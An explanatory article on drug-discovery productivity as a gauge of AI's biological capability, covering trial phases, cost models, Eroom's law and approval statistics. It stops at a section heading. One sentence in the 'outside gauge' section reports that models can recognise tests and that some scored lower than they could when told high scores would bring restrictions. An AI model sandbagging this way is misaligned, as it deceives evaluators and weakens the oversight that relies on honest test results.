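# Drug discovery productivity as a measure of AI's biological capability

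## What drug development involves and what is being gauged

Drug development is the process of turning an idea about a disease into a medicine that a regulator allows doctors to prescribe. It is slow, and most attempts fail. Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Principles of early drug discovery* that it can take 12 to 15 years and cost more than $1 billion. Because spending is so high and approvals are so few, companies and investors closely track both. Research and development (R&D) productivity is the output of drug research, usually counted in approved medicines, relative to the money and time spent.

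Companies now use AI to choose what a drug should act on and to design the drug, so some people treat these counts as a real-world test of how much AI helps with biology. They reason that if the systems are as capable as their test scores suggest, new drugs should arrive in greater numbers, sooner, or with fewer failures along the way. Whether the counts are a good test depends on what happens between the first idea and the pharmacy, and on what we mean by ability in biology.

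### From a target to a candidate

A project usually begins with a target, the molecule in the body (most often a protein) that the drug will act on. Researchers pick it based on genetic or biochemical evidence that ties it to the disease, then validate it by confirming that it is involved and that altering its activity would help patients. Hughes and colleagues point out that the evidence behind a target may take many years to build up before anyone starts a costly programme.

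*Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a 2025 review, describes the next stage, the search for a molecule. Chemists first look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target and disturb its function. They may run automated tests on huge collections of compounds, build up from small fragments that bind weakly, or search by computer. A hit is rarely fit to be a drug. It may also bind to other proteins, it may fail to dissolve, or the liver may break it down within minutes. So the chemists design, make and test one variant after another, trying to improve several properties without worsening the rest. The molecule they choose to take forward is the drug candidate.

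The company then tests the candidate's safety in the laboratory and in animals. In the United States, it must next apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, for permission to start human trials. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application must include the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the trials and any earlier results in people. Reviewers have 30 days to respond, and they rarely block a trial.

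The Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process*, an older chart, allots six and a half years to everything up to this point. Its rule of thumb is that of 5,000 compounds evaluated, five enter human trials and one wins approval, so nearly all are eliminated before human testing. This early stretch is also where AI has been used most so far. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) looked at AI-enabled programmes in small and young drug companies. (The institute is the research arm of IQVIA, which sells clinical-trial services and health data.) The largest share of programmes had used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Fewer had used it to find the target, and only a handful had done both.

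### Trials in people

Phase I mostly tests safety and how the body handles the drug. Doctors give it to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, and raise the dose while watching for side effects. Cancer drugs are instead tested in patients with that cancer. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works, in up to several hundred people who have the disease. These trials are still too small to prove a benefit, so companies use them to decide whether a large trial is worth running and how to design it. That large trial, Phase III, has to show that the drug helps a defined group of patients. Because it is bigger and longer, it can also reveal rare or slow-developing side effects.

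A company that gets this far applies for approval. According to UF Biotility at the University of Florida, the FDA expects adequate data from two large controlled trials, and the application must contain everything about the drug from the preclinical data onwards.

Estimates of the phase transition rate, the share of programmes in one phase that move on to the next, vary by source. The FDA's guide gives round, undated figures. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) uses data on 10,954 programmes tracked in the commercial database Biomedtracker between 2014 and 2023.

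| Stage | Participants | Length of a study | Moving on, FDA | Moving on, Chancellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | None | Not given | Not given | 91.8% |

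Multiplying Chancellor's four rates gives 6.7%, or about one approval for every fifteen programmes that enter Phase I. Multiplying the FDA's three rates gives nearly the same result, 6 or 7%, but the heaviest losses are in Phase III in the FDA's figures and in Phase II in Chancellor's. That difference matters a good deal to anyone hoping to see AI's influence at one particular stage.

The success rate also depends on what is counted. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease, so a drug that a company tries against five diseases and gets approved for one counts as one success and four failures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues counted the drugs themselves in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. Eighteen large companies had 2,092 active ingredients in trials between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals, or about 13%. These companies are also not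 a cross-section of the industry, so the gap between 13% and 6.7% has more than one cause.

The studies in the FDA's guide would take under seven years end to end, but real programmes take longer. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer put the full clinical course at 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 8.3 years. IQVIA (2026) lists slow patient enrolment and gaps between trials among the causes of delay. Enrolment alone took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. Knowing more biology does little to shorten these delays.

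### R&D productivity and its measures

In a 2023 study of 14 large companies, IQVIA split productivity into efficiency, the cost per approval, and effectiveness, the value of each approval. Most arguments about productivity concern the cost. Cost per approval covers all research spending, including failures, so at Chancellor's success rates the cost of one new medicine includes about fifteen programmes in Phase I, seven in Phase II and two in Phase III. IQVIA also adds what the money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, so a slow drug costs more than a fast one even if the company spends the same on both. Choices like these help explain why estimates differ so much. Wang and colleagues cite one of $2.6 billion per drug and a more recent one of $879 million. From 1950, approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar halved about every nine years, a pattern that analysts call Eroom's law.

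Because approvals come so late, people who want an earlier measure track parts of the process. Candidates per dollar is the number of molecules a company brings to the start of safety studies, divided by what it spends. A company can raise this number by getting better at discovery or by accepting weaker molecules. Transition rates, the shares of candidates that advance from one stage to the next, fall when weaker molecules fail in trials, but that takes some years. Time to clinic, the time from the start of a project to the first dose in a human, can be observed quickly but does not show whether the drug works.

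These measures can move in different directions, and calling them all "productivity" hides this. O'Dwyer, drawing on the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*, wrote in May 2026 that clinical productivity had improved in 2025, largely because of stronger late-stage results. But the report's published summary lists as a key finding that the improvement in productivity "was not sustained", because trials ran longer and the gaps between them grew by three months. Both accounts accept that timelines lengthened, but they use "productivity" to mean different things.

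### AI biological capability

AI biological capability is the ability of AI systems to do the tasks that make up biological research, such as recalling and applying facts, planning an experiment, working out why one failed, predicting a protein's structure or designing a molecule. Very different systems do these tasks.

General language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from text and can handle almost any subject. In biology, they explain, plan and troubleshoot. Specialised tools learn from biological or chemical data and do narrower jobs. A protein-structure predictor, for example, uses the sequence of building blocks in a protein to compute the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. Diffusion models, another type of specialised tool, generate new molecules. Wang and colleagues describe how developers add random noise to data on known molecules, step by step, until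 only noise remains, and train a network to reverse the process. Given fresh noise and the shape of the pocket on a target where a drug could bind, the network can then produce a new molecule to fit that pocket.

A good record for drugs from a specialised tool is therefore weak evidence about language models, and vice versa. However, the distinction has begun to weaken. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, notes that general-purpose AI agents can now operate specialised tools for people who could not have run them alone.

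Researchers test these abilities directly in two main ways, with benchmarks and uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score AI systems, often against human experts. In an uplift trial, some participants get AI, while others do not and might have only the internet. Researchers compare the results to measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team can do with AI than without it. Unlike a benchmark score, uplift depends on the person as much as on the system. The same model may greatly change a novice's work but save an expert only a few hours. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether novices or experts gain more from AI in dangerous biology.

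### Why anyone wants an outside gauge

Drug statistics are a less direct way to learn about AI's biological capability than testing the systems themselves, but the direct tests have known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in real use. Models can use shortcuts to find the right answers to multiple-choice questions. In one medical study that they cite, models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some have scored lower than they could when told that a high score would bring restrictions. The leading systems already match or beat experts on many biology benchmarks, which leaves little room for those benchmarks to measure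 further improvement.

Uplift trials come closer to real work, but they are rare and expensive. Laws also limit them in the areas that worry governments most. A study of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could itself breach security laws or treaties, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Some early trials were small, and their results soon became outdated as newer models came out.

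A drug trial avoids several of these problems. A model cannot have memorised the result of a trial that has not happened, the world could always use more good medicines, and the trial tests whether patients get better.

### When a statistic is a good gauge

To serve as a proxy for AI's capability, a statistic must change when that capability changes, change soon afterward, and change little for any other reason.

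If AI became far better at biology and drug discovery productivity did not change, productivity would be useless as a gauge of AI's capability, however carefully analysts compiled the figures. This can happen when AI improves a step that was not limiting productivity. If a drug fails in Phase II because its target had little to do with the disease, for example, a better-designed molecule against the same target would fail too. Most of the programmes in Roland's sample used AI for the molecule.

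The slowness of drug development has long made it hard to judge new discovery technology. The trade journal GEN (2006) reported on an industry summit where speakers discussed why a wave of such technology had coincided with falling productivity. One speaker, Dr Forster, thought this might be a coincidence and said the time to judge would come in five to ten years, once the resulting drugs were in trials. Approvals take even longer. With six and a half years of laboratory work and ten of clinical development, a project begun in early 2026 would reach approval in about 2042, and drugs approved in 2026 would come from projects begun around 2010. Analysts call a measure like this a lagging indicator, one that moves years after a change in capability. Time to clinic is closer to a leading indicator, which moves soon after the change.

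The hardest condition to meet is that little besides AI's capability should affect the measure. Bengio and colleagues describe this problem with cyberattacks. Recorded attacks might rise because AI is helping attackers or only because defenders have become better at detecting them, and incident reports seldom show which. Drug statistics have the same problem. Phase I success fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, which Chancellor attributes largely to changes in company strategy rather than worse science. Companies now enrol patients earlier, look for signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak drugs sooner, which saves them the cost of a larger trial. They have also moved towards cancer, where 4.7% of new drugs entering Phase I reach approval, against 19.1% for blood disorders. Chancellor suggests that a falling rate may be welcome if companies are taking on diseases such as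 Alzheimer's, where most attempts fail.

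## How a gain at one stage passes into industry totals

AI usually improves one step of drug development at a time, whereas an industry total covers every step and every failure, so much of a gain at one step can disappear in the total. Simple arithmetic shows how much. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly set out the standard version of this calculation in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), which others have since copied. For instance, IQVIA's *A new look at R&D productivity* applies much the same method to 14 large companies.

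### The productivity equation

Paul and colleagues wrote R&D productivity as a proportion:

productivity ∝ (programmes in progress × probability of success × value) ÷ (cycle time × cost)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Programmes in progress are the projects a company has under way. The probability of success is the chance that a project ends in a launched medicine, and value is what that medicine is worth to patients and the company. Cycle time is how long a project takes, and cost is what the company spends on it.

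The equation is more useful for showing the direction of a change than for calculating its size. A company with 100 projects that each take ten years finishes ten a year, and if one in ten succeeds, it launches one medicine a year. If each project takes five years instead, the company launches two medicines a year, but only if it starts and pays for twenty new projects a year instead of ten. Approvals and yearly spending both double, so the cost per approval stays the same apart from the cost of capital, which falls because money is tied up for less time. The cost per approval also stays the same if AI lets the company run twice as many projects of the same quality, because approvals and spending again both double.

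Cost per approval fully reflects only two of the five terms, the probability of success and the cost of a project. It partly reflects cycle time, through what the money could have earned elsewhere. It does not include the number of projects or the value of the medicines, so it would miss some of the gains AI might bring.

### A worked example

To estimate the cost of one new medicine, Paul and colleagues start from a single launch and work backwards. Regulators approve 91% of applications, so one launch takes 1.1 applications. Of the drugs in Phase III, 70% reach an application, so one launch takes 1.6 Phase III drugs. Repeating this calculation back to the first search for a molecule gives 24 projects per launch at that stage. They then multiply the number of projects at each stage by the cost per project and add up the stages. The success rates come from 13 large companies and from Lilly's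 own records. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) reproduce them alongside other estimates in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*.

| Stage | Cost of one project ($m) | Share that pass | Projects per launch | Cost per launch ($m) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 | 80% | 24.3 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hit to lead | 2.5 | 75% | 19.4 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Lead optimisation | 10 | 85% | 14.6 | 146 | 2.0 |
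| Preclinical safety | 5 | 69% | 12.4 | 62 | 1.0 |
| Phase I | 15 | 54% | 8.6 | 128 | 1.5 |
| Phase II | 40 | 34% | 4.6 | 185 | 2.5 |
| Phase III | 150 | 70% | 1.6 | 235 | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review | 40 | 91% | 1.1 | 44 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | | 873 | 13.5 |

A "lead" is a hit that chemists have improved enough to justify serious optimisation. The $873 million is out-of-pocket spending, including about $281 million on work before human trials. Paul and colleagues also add a cost of capital of 11% a year, from when a company spends the money until launch. A dollar spent on the first screening, 13 years before launch, therefore counts as almost four dollars, and the total rises to about $1,778 million.

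The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves the rest of the figures alone.

| Change | Out-of-pocket cost per launch ($m) | Cost per launch with capital ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 873 | 1,778 |
| All work before human trials becomes free | 592 (−32%) | 954 (−46%) |
| Phase I success rises from 54% to 75% | 759 (−13%) | 1,471 (−17%) |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 50% | 683 (−22%) | 1,325 (−25%) |
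| Work before human trials takes half as long | 873 (0%) | 1,682 (−5%) |

Free discovery saves the most, but cutting the cost of finding molecules can take no more than a third off the out-of-pocket total, because the other two-thirds goes on trials and the regulator's review. Savings from a higher Phase II success rate can keep growing until every drug passes. At a rate of about 65%, they would equal the savings from free discovery.

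Halving discovery time, which companies like to advertise, barely reduces cost per approval if spending stays the same. It brings a medicine to patients almost three years sooner, which is worth a great deal, but cost per approval reflects only the saving on the cost of capital.

The dollar amounts are debatable. Vieira (2020) cites a later study by DiMasi and colleagues that put the out-of-pocket cost at $1,395 million in 2013 dollars. According to Wonder (2021), in *How much does it cost to research and develop a new drug?*, published estimates that include the cost of capital range from $161 million to $4.54 billion. The percentages in the table are more reliable because they depend only on how costs and failures are divided among the stages. They still vary with the success rates, and the estimates of Phase II success that Kimmitt and Vieira collected range from about 20% to 58%. With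 Paul's costs and Chancellor's lower success rates for 2014 to 2023, raising Phase II success to 50% saves 33% instead of 22%.

### Why Phase II has the most leverage

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), an article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery by a group led by the computational chemist Andreas Bender, models how improvements in drug development affect its results. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, says in his essay *AI in Drug R&D* that the group compared equivalent improvements in speed, cost and probability of success, and that clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. In an earlier *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender and Cortés-Ciriano (2021) had similarly concluded that changes in clinical success rates matter most, which makes it important to choose well which compound to take forward.

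Shaywitz gives the ranking without the sizes, but Paul's table shows where such a ranking comes from. Halving the failures in Phase II, so that 67% of drugs pass, would cut the out-of-pocket cost per launch by 33%. Halving them in Phase III would save 17%, in Phase I 14%, and in preclinical safety work 6%. Two out of three drugs that enter Phase II fail there, and with each one the company also loses what it spent on discovery and Phase I. Each Phase III failure costs more, but there are far fewer of them.

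In the earliest stages, by contrast, saving money matters more than avoiding failures, as Szalay argues in an OECD chapter on AI in drug discovery. In the table, halving the cost of lead optimisation saves 8% of the total, while halving its failures saves 2%. Szalay also estimates that a 20% lower failure rate at every step would halve the cost of a project. That looks high on Paul's figures, which give a saving of about a third, or nearly 40% including the cost of capital.

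Shaywitz complains that AI work has concentrated on the search for hits and other molecules that bind, where data are plentiful and a laboratory can check an answer quickly. Databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some target, but marketed drugs number only in the thousands, so AI can add many active molecules without adding many drugs. In an essay that Shaywitz discusses, Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, similarly fears that AI applied to poorly understood biology may mostly generate failures faster.

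Better molecules could still help in Phase II. Shaywitz notes that a drug may fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because it does not bind its target well enough in the body. Trials also fail because of bad design. Since only some Phase II failures come from a wrong idea about the disease, a company that used AI purely for chemistry might see some gain there, though probably a smaller one than it would get from better targets.

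### When the stages depend on each other

The calculation so far assumes that each success rate can change without affecting the others. Jack Scannell, the analyst who coined the name Eroom's law, thinks this is a serious mistake. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Pablo Lubroth, he says that the models companies use to value drugs treat success in one phase as statistically independent of success in the next. If that were true, he points out, nobody would have a reason to run Phase II trials, whose whole purpose is to predict Phase III.

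He and John Mellnik proposed a fix in 2025. They split the drugs entering each stage into good and bad ones. A stage's success rate is then the share of good drugs times the chance that a good drug passes, plus the share of bad drugs times the chance that a bad drug passes.

In a hypothetical pipeline, 100 drugs enter Phase II and 25 of them work. Phase II passes 80% of the effective drugs and 20% of the ineffective ones, so 20 effective and 15 ineffective drugs advance, a success rate of 35%. Phase III passes 90% of the effective drugs and 10% of the ineffective ones, leaving 18 effective drugs and one or two ineffective ones, a success rate of 56%.

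If AI improves the choice of targets so that 50 of the 100 drugs work, the same Phase II trials pass 40 working drugs and 10 duds, a rate of 50%. Phase III then passes 36 of the working drugs and one dud, so its success rate rises to 74% even though the trials themselves haven't changed. Approvals rise from about 20 to 37. An analyst who raised only the Phase II rate, from 35% to 50%, would have predicted 28. Changing the rate at a single stage therefore underestimates both the gain from better drugs entering trials and the harm from worse ones.

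Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, had already built a fuller model on this idea. They criticise frameworks such as Paul's for leaving the links between stages out of the numbers, though they grant that the accompanying text often discusses them. Their central term is predictive validity, or how well a test ranks drug candidates by their eventual success in patients, which they express as a correlation coefficient, ρ. At zero, the test gives no information about success in patients, and at one, it ranks the candidates exactly as the final outcome would.

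Each candidate in the model has two scores, one on the test and one on the eventual outcome. Both follow bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. The company takes forward the candidates that score above a threshold on the test, and the model calculates how many of those also clear a second threshold, the one for real success. In symbols, with Y for the test score and R for the outcome, the share of good choices is:

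P(Y ≥ y* and R ≥ r*) ÷ P(Y ≥ y*)

Here y* and r* are the two thresholds. Raising y* means testing more molecules. A company that takes only the best of 10,000 molecules sets a higher y* than one that takes the best of 100, and it needs enough laboratory capacity to test them all.

The table shows the results of these equations when one in a hundred candidates would succeed if a company developed it. Each entry is the chance that the chosen molecule is one that would succeed.

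| Molecules tested for each one chosen | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 21% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 28% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 35% | 57% |

A company whose test has a correlation of 0.4 can raise its chance of success from 21% to 35% by testing a hundred times as many molecules. It can get the same result with the original 10,000 molecules by using a test with a correlation of 0.5. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug research would regard that 0.1 difference as too small to notice, and might have no way to measure it. Testing a hundred times as many molecules helps a lot when the test is good, but very little when it hardly predicts anything.

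Adding more tests does not easily make up for poor ones. Scannell and Bosley calculate how many candidates a company must screen to find one true success, assuming that a tenth of candidates would succeed and that each test passes a tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients needs 14 candidates, two tests at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70. A second test can even make the choices worse if it agrees closely with the first but is only weakly related to results in patients. This matters for AI because a system trained to predict the results of a laboratory test is built to agree with that test. It can save the laboratory a great deal of work without improving predictions of what happens in people.

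Scannell and Bosley's model is mathematical, but the history they draw from it is a hypothesis. They propose that productivity fell because tests that predict well lead to good treatments, after which researchers move on to diseases whose tests are poor. Nobody can check this properly, because that would mean giving people large numbers of drug candidates regardless of how the candidates had scored. Scannell and Bosley also tried distributions other than the bell curve, which often gave similar results but sometimes different ones.

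Even so, the model plausibly explains why productivity fell over sixty years of faster chemistry and cheaper sequencing. AI could repeat the pattern or break it. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. He was more hopeful about companies that start with realistic human biology and use AI to cover more of it.

### Dilution

An industry average includes drugs developed without AI. Suppose 1% of launches come from programmes with the Phase I gain in the worked example, where the success rate rises from 54% to 75%. Their cost per launch falls by 13%, but the industry average falls by only 0.13%, or just over $1 million on $873 million. If instead 1% of projects at the start have this gain, the average falls by 0.18%, because those projects produce more than 1% of launches.

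A fair guess is that AI-enabled drugs have made up about 1% of drug programmes so far. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor's review, cites a count presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had ever entered human trials, eight of which had completed Phase II. The 117 drugs equal about 1% of the 10,954 programmes in Chancellor's data for 2014 to 2023. The comparison is rough because the programmes in Chancellor's data are pairings of a drug with a disease, and "AI-enabled" can mean many things.

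Chance would hide an effect far larger than 0.13%. With about 50 approvals a year, chance alone moves the count by about seven in either direction. If every programme in the industry had the Phase I gain and spending stayed the same, approvals would rise by seven or eight a year. Even if nothing else changed, an analyst would need several years of data to distinguish that increase from chance.

As more companies use AI, projects without it dilute the industry average less. Once most new projects rely on AI, the industry average will come close to the average for AI projects, but few projects without AI will remain for comparison.

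### The lag

The delay that makes approvals a lagging indicator also determines which generation of AI they can reflect. *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)*, from Evaluate, which sells data on the drug industry, gives 9.3 years from Phase I to approval for 2016 to 2025. At that pace, a drug approved in the middle of 2026 would have entered Phase I in early 2017. Based on Paul's durations for the earlier stages, the project would have started in late 2011, the chemistry that led to the molecule would have run from 2014 to 2016, and the molecule would have been chosen in about 2016.

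Drug approvals in 2026 reflect the AI of roughly 2011 to 2016, to the extent that they reflect AI at all. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, achieved its breakthrough in accuracy in late 2020, and ChatGPT appeared in 2022. A typical drug whose molecule was chosen with AlphaFold's help in 2021 would win approval in about 2031, and one whose molecule was chosen with the systems of 2026 would win approval in about 2036.

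The delay has also been growing, with the median development time used in that index rising from 8.4 to 9.3 years within five years, according to Norstella's *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)*. Because each year's approvals include projects that started in different years, a sudden jump in AI's ability would show up as a gradual rise over several years.

AI that helps late in the process affects approvals much sooner than AI that helps early. Shaywitz thinks AI will probably improve finding suitable patients, choosing trial sites, managing data and drafting documents for regulators. Given Paul's durations for each stage, better patient recruitment for Phase III could affect approvals within four years, and faster drafting within two. The first visible effect of AI on approvals may therefore come from help with paperwork and logistics, which would be weak evidence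 of how well AI understands biology.

### When better AI makes the figures look worse

Cost per approval, in its simplest form, divides this year's spending by this year's approvals, but the spending and the approvals belong to different generations of drugs. If companies respond to the promise of AI by spending 50% more on work before human trials, total spending immediately rises by 16% on Paul's figures. Any extra medicines arrive a decade later. Until then, measured productivity falls, however good the new molecules are.

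Cheap molecules can also lower the average quality of the drugs that enter trials. At Paul's success rates, a company that sends 100 drugs into Phase I launches about 12 of them. If AI supplies another 100 at no cost, but these are only half as likely to pass Phase II, at 17%, about six more drugs launch. The company now has 18 medicines instead of 12, and patients are better off.

The share of drugs that go from Phase I to approval drops from 11.7% to 8.8%. Each additional launch costs about $905 million in trials and review alone, more than the $873 million the company used to pay including discovery. The success rate and the cost per launch both get worse because AI did something useful. If the extra drugs were only a quarter as likely to pass as the original ones, the company might do better not to develop them, but a reader can't tell from the success rate alone which case applies.

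Extra candidates also need patients, and when more trials recruit the same people, each one takes longer to fill and costs more. If Phase II and Phase III each took a year longer, with no other change in spending, the cost per launch, including the cost of capital, would rise by 18%. That would cancel the 17% saved by raising Phase I success from 54% to 75%, the kind of improvement that some early counts of AI-derived drugs suggest.

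In the interview, Scannell argues that high prices for cancer drugs drew so much money into the field that companies now pursue too many candidates against a limited set of targets, arguably raising failure rates. He expects AI to set off similar gold rushes, with companies crowding into any steps it makes much cheaper. The profits may then go to whoever controls the steps that remain scarce.

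## What industry-wide productivity figures show

The longest record of drug productivity begins in 1950, so it covers decades of laboratory technology that preceded present AI systems. Any gain from AI has to appear as an improvement on the existing trend.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the drug and biotechnology industries' R&D spending, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. They counted both chemical compounds and biologics (medicines made in living cells, such as antibodies). Approvals per billion dollars fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, a result Scannell reviews in the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay on AI in science. Over the same period, DNA sequencing, chemical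 screening and other tools became enormously cheaper, much as computer chips did under Moore's law ("Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards).

The trend fits a simple formula:

drugs per $ billion in year t = drugs per $ billion in 1950 × 2^(−(t − 1950)/9)

Approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D spending halved about 6.7 times in sixty years, which gives the hundredfold fall. Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, so the fall came from rising spending, which must have grown by about 8% a year after inflation. Comparing approvals with spending five years earlier, instead of the same year's spending, barely changes the trend. When spending grows at a steady rate, the five-year delay multiplies every point by about 1.5 and leaves the slope unchanged.

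Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes, and he told Lubroth that these still look broadly correct for the years up to 2010. One, which they called "better than the Beatles", is that a new drug must improve on a growing back catalogue of old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Off-patent medicines made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, according to the OECD essay. Companies therefore move to diseases where earlier research failed, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

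The "cautious regulator" refers to safety rules that tighten after each scandal and rarely loosen. Scannell would now rename it, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect public expectations, and few people would want to return to the way doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s. "Throw money at it" was the habit of responding to problems with bigger budgets, which high profits made affordable. He suspects this habit has weakened since returns began to fall around 2000.

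The last cause was a "basic research brute-force bias", a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in patients. Clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years while those tools improved. AI for biology could change this cause more directly than the other three. Even a system that predicted disease very well would not affect cheap competitors or safety rules, so approvals per dollar could keep falling while the science improved.

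Analysts also have to combine datasets that changed over the decades, and an FDA approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s. These problems could hardly account for a hundredfold fall in productivity, but they could affect the much smaller changes measured since 2010.

### The break around 2010

Ringel, Scannell and colleagues argued in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the decline in drug approvals per dollar had ended. According to the OECD essay's summary of their work, approvals per dollar rose modestly after about 2010, while yearly approvals roughly doubled. If the old trend had continued, a billion dollars in 2025 would have bought less than a third as many new drugs as in 2010, so even a flat rate since then would be a large change.

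They attribute the gain partly to genetics. Researchers can now find groups of patients whose disease comes from a single faulty gene, and build laboratory tests for such diseases that predict results in patients fairly well. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, where single genes matter less. The gain also had a drawback, because the number of eligible patients per new drug fell. A count of approvals gives a medicine for a few hundred people the same weight as one for millions.

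Current AI cannot be the cause, since drugs approved in the early 2010s came from projects that began around the turn of the century.

Sources disagree about whether productivity has risen since the break. Scannell told Lubroth in an interview that approvals per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since 2010. If approvals doubled and the ratio stayed flat, spending must have roughly doubled too. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an investor's essay in The Century of Biology, cites Scannell for the claim that the decline has continued steadily, but he doesn't describe his data that way in the interview.

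*The pharmaceutical productivity gap*, a 2024 review in Drug Discovery Today, is more pessimistic. It analyses the finances of the 200 largest drug companies, approvals, and more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023. It estimates R&D costs at more than $3.5 billion per new drug and treats the recent stabilisation as a pause, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials. The disagreement is over whether productivity has risen slightly, stayed flat or fallen slightly since 2010. None of these accounts shows a jump in the years when companies adopted AI.

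### Approvals and launches up to 2026

Approval counts, without spending, are the easiest series to update. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) gives ten years of counts for "novel" drugs, those whose active ingredients the agency had never approved before.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

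Approvals totaled 228 in the first five years and 237 in the last five, a rise of 4%. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which American law defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the country. The agency classed 20 of the 46 as first in their class, meaning they work differently from any existing treatment.

Approvals have come faster in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 by 9 October, a pace of about 60 a year. The approved products vary widely. They include an obesity pill with a potential market of many millions of people, three agents that make tissue visible in scans, and two drugs for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a very rare disease in which bone forms where it should not.

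The total for 2025 depends on what is counted. A separate FDA centre handles vaccines and gene therapies, and adding its products raises the 2025 figure from 46 to 58. The IQVIA Institute instead counts new active substances when they reach the market. It found 53 launches in the United States in 2025 and 79 worldwide, 30 of which launched only in China.

Drug launches worldwide have been rising. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reports 69 in 2023, six more than in 2022. But the institute does not expect the rise to continue, and forecasts 350 to 400 launches over the next five years, against 388 over the last five. The forecast is based on the drugs now in late trials and on past success rates, so it does not account for any effect AI may have on those rates.

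### How large a change would stand out

Some of the year-to-year change in approval counts is chance. If approvals arrive independently at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. At an average of 50 approvals a year, that is about seven, so roughly two years in three should fall between 43 and 57 even if nothing changes in the laboratories, the companies or the agency.

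Comparing two periods adds uncertainty, because chance affects both. The table gives the rise an analyst would need to see to rule out chance with about 95% confidence.

| Comparison, at 50 approvals a year | Difference needed | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| One year against a known long-run average | 14 | 28% |
| One year against the year before | 20 | 40% |
| Five years against the previous five | 45 | 18% |
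| Ten years against the previous ten | 63 | 13% |

These thresholds are, if anything, too low. The ten annual FDA approval counts have a standard deviation of about 10, mostly because of the 22 approvals in 2016, so factors other than chance also affected them.

By this standard, the 4% rise between the two halves of the last decade is not meaningful. The 2026 count of 46 approvals by 9 October is more notable. At the ten-year average, with approvals spread evenly over the year, the agency would have approved about 36 drugs by that date. Chance alone would produce 46 or more about 6% of the time, or once or twice in two decades. If the increase does have a cause, it is unlikely to be AI for designing molecules, because the chemistry behind most of these drugs dates from about 2014 to 2016.

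The same arithmetic gives the time needed to detect a lasting improvement. If AI adds d approvals a year to a base of 50, an analyst needs about 400/d² years of data before the change and as many after it. A gain of 25 a year would stand out in the first year, but a gain of five would take 16 years of data on each side. If AI-enabled drugs made up 1% of the industry's programmes and succeeded twice as often as the others, they would add half an approval a year, which would take 1,600 years on each side to detect. Analysts can therefore use the approval count to show that AI has not transformed the industry's output, but not to distinguish a useful improvement from none.

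### IQVIA's productivity index

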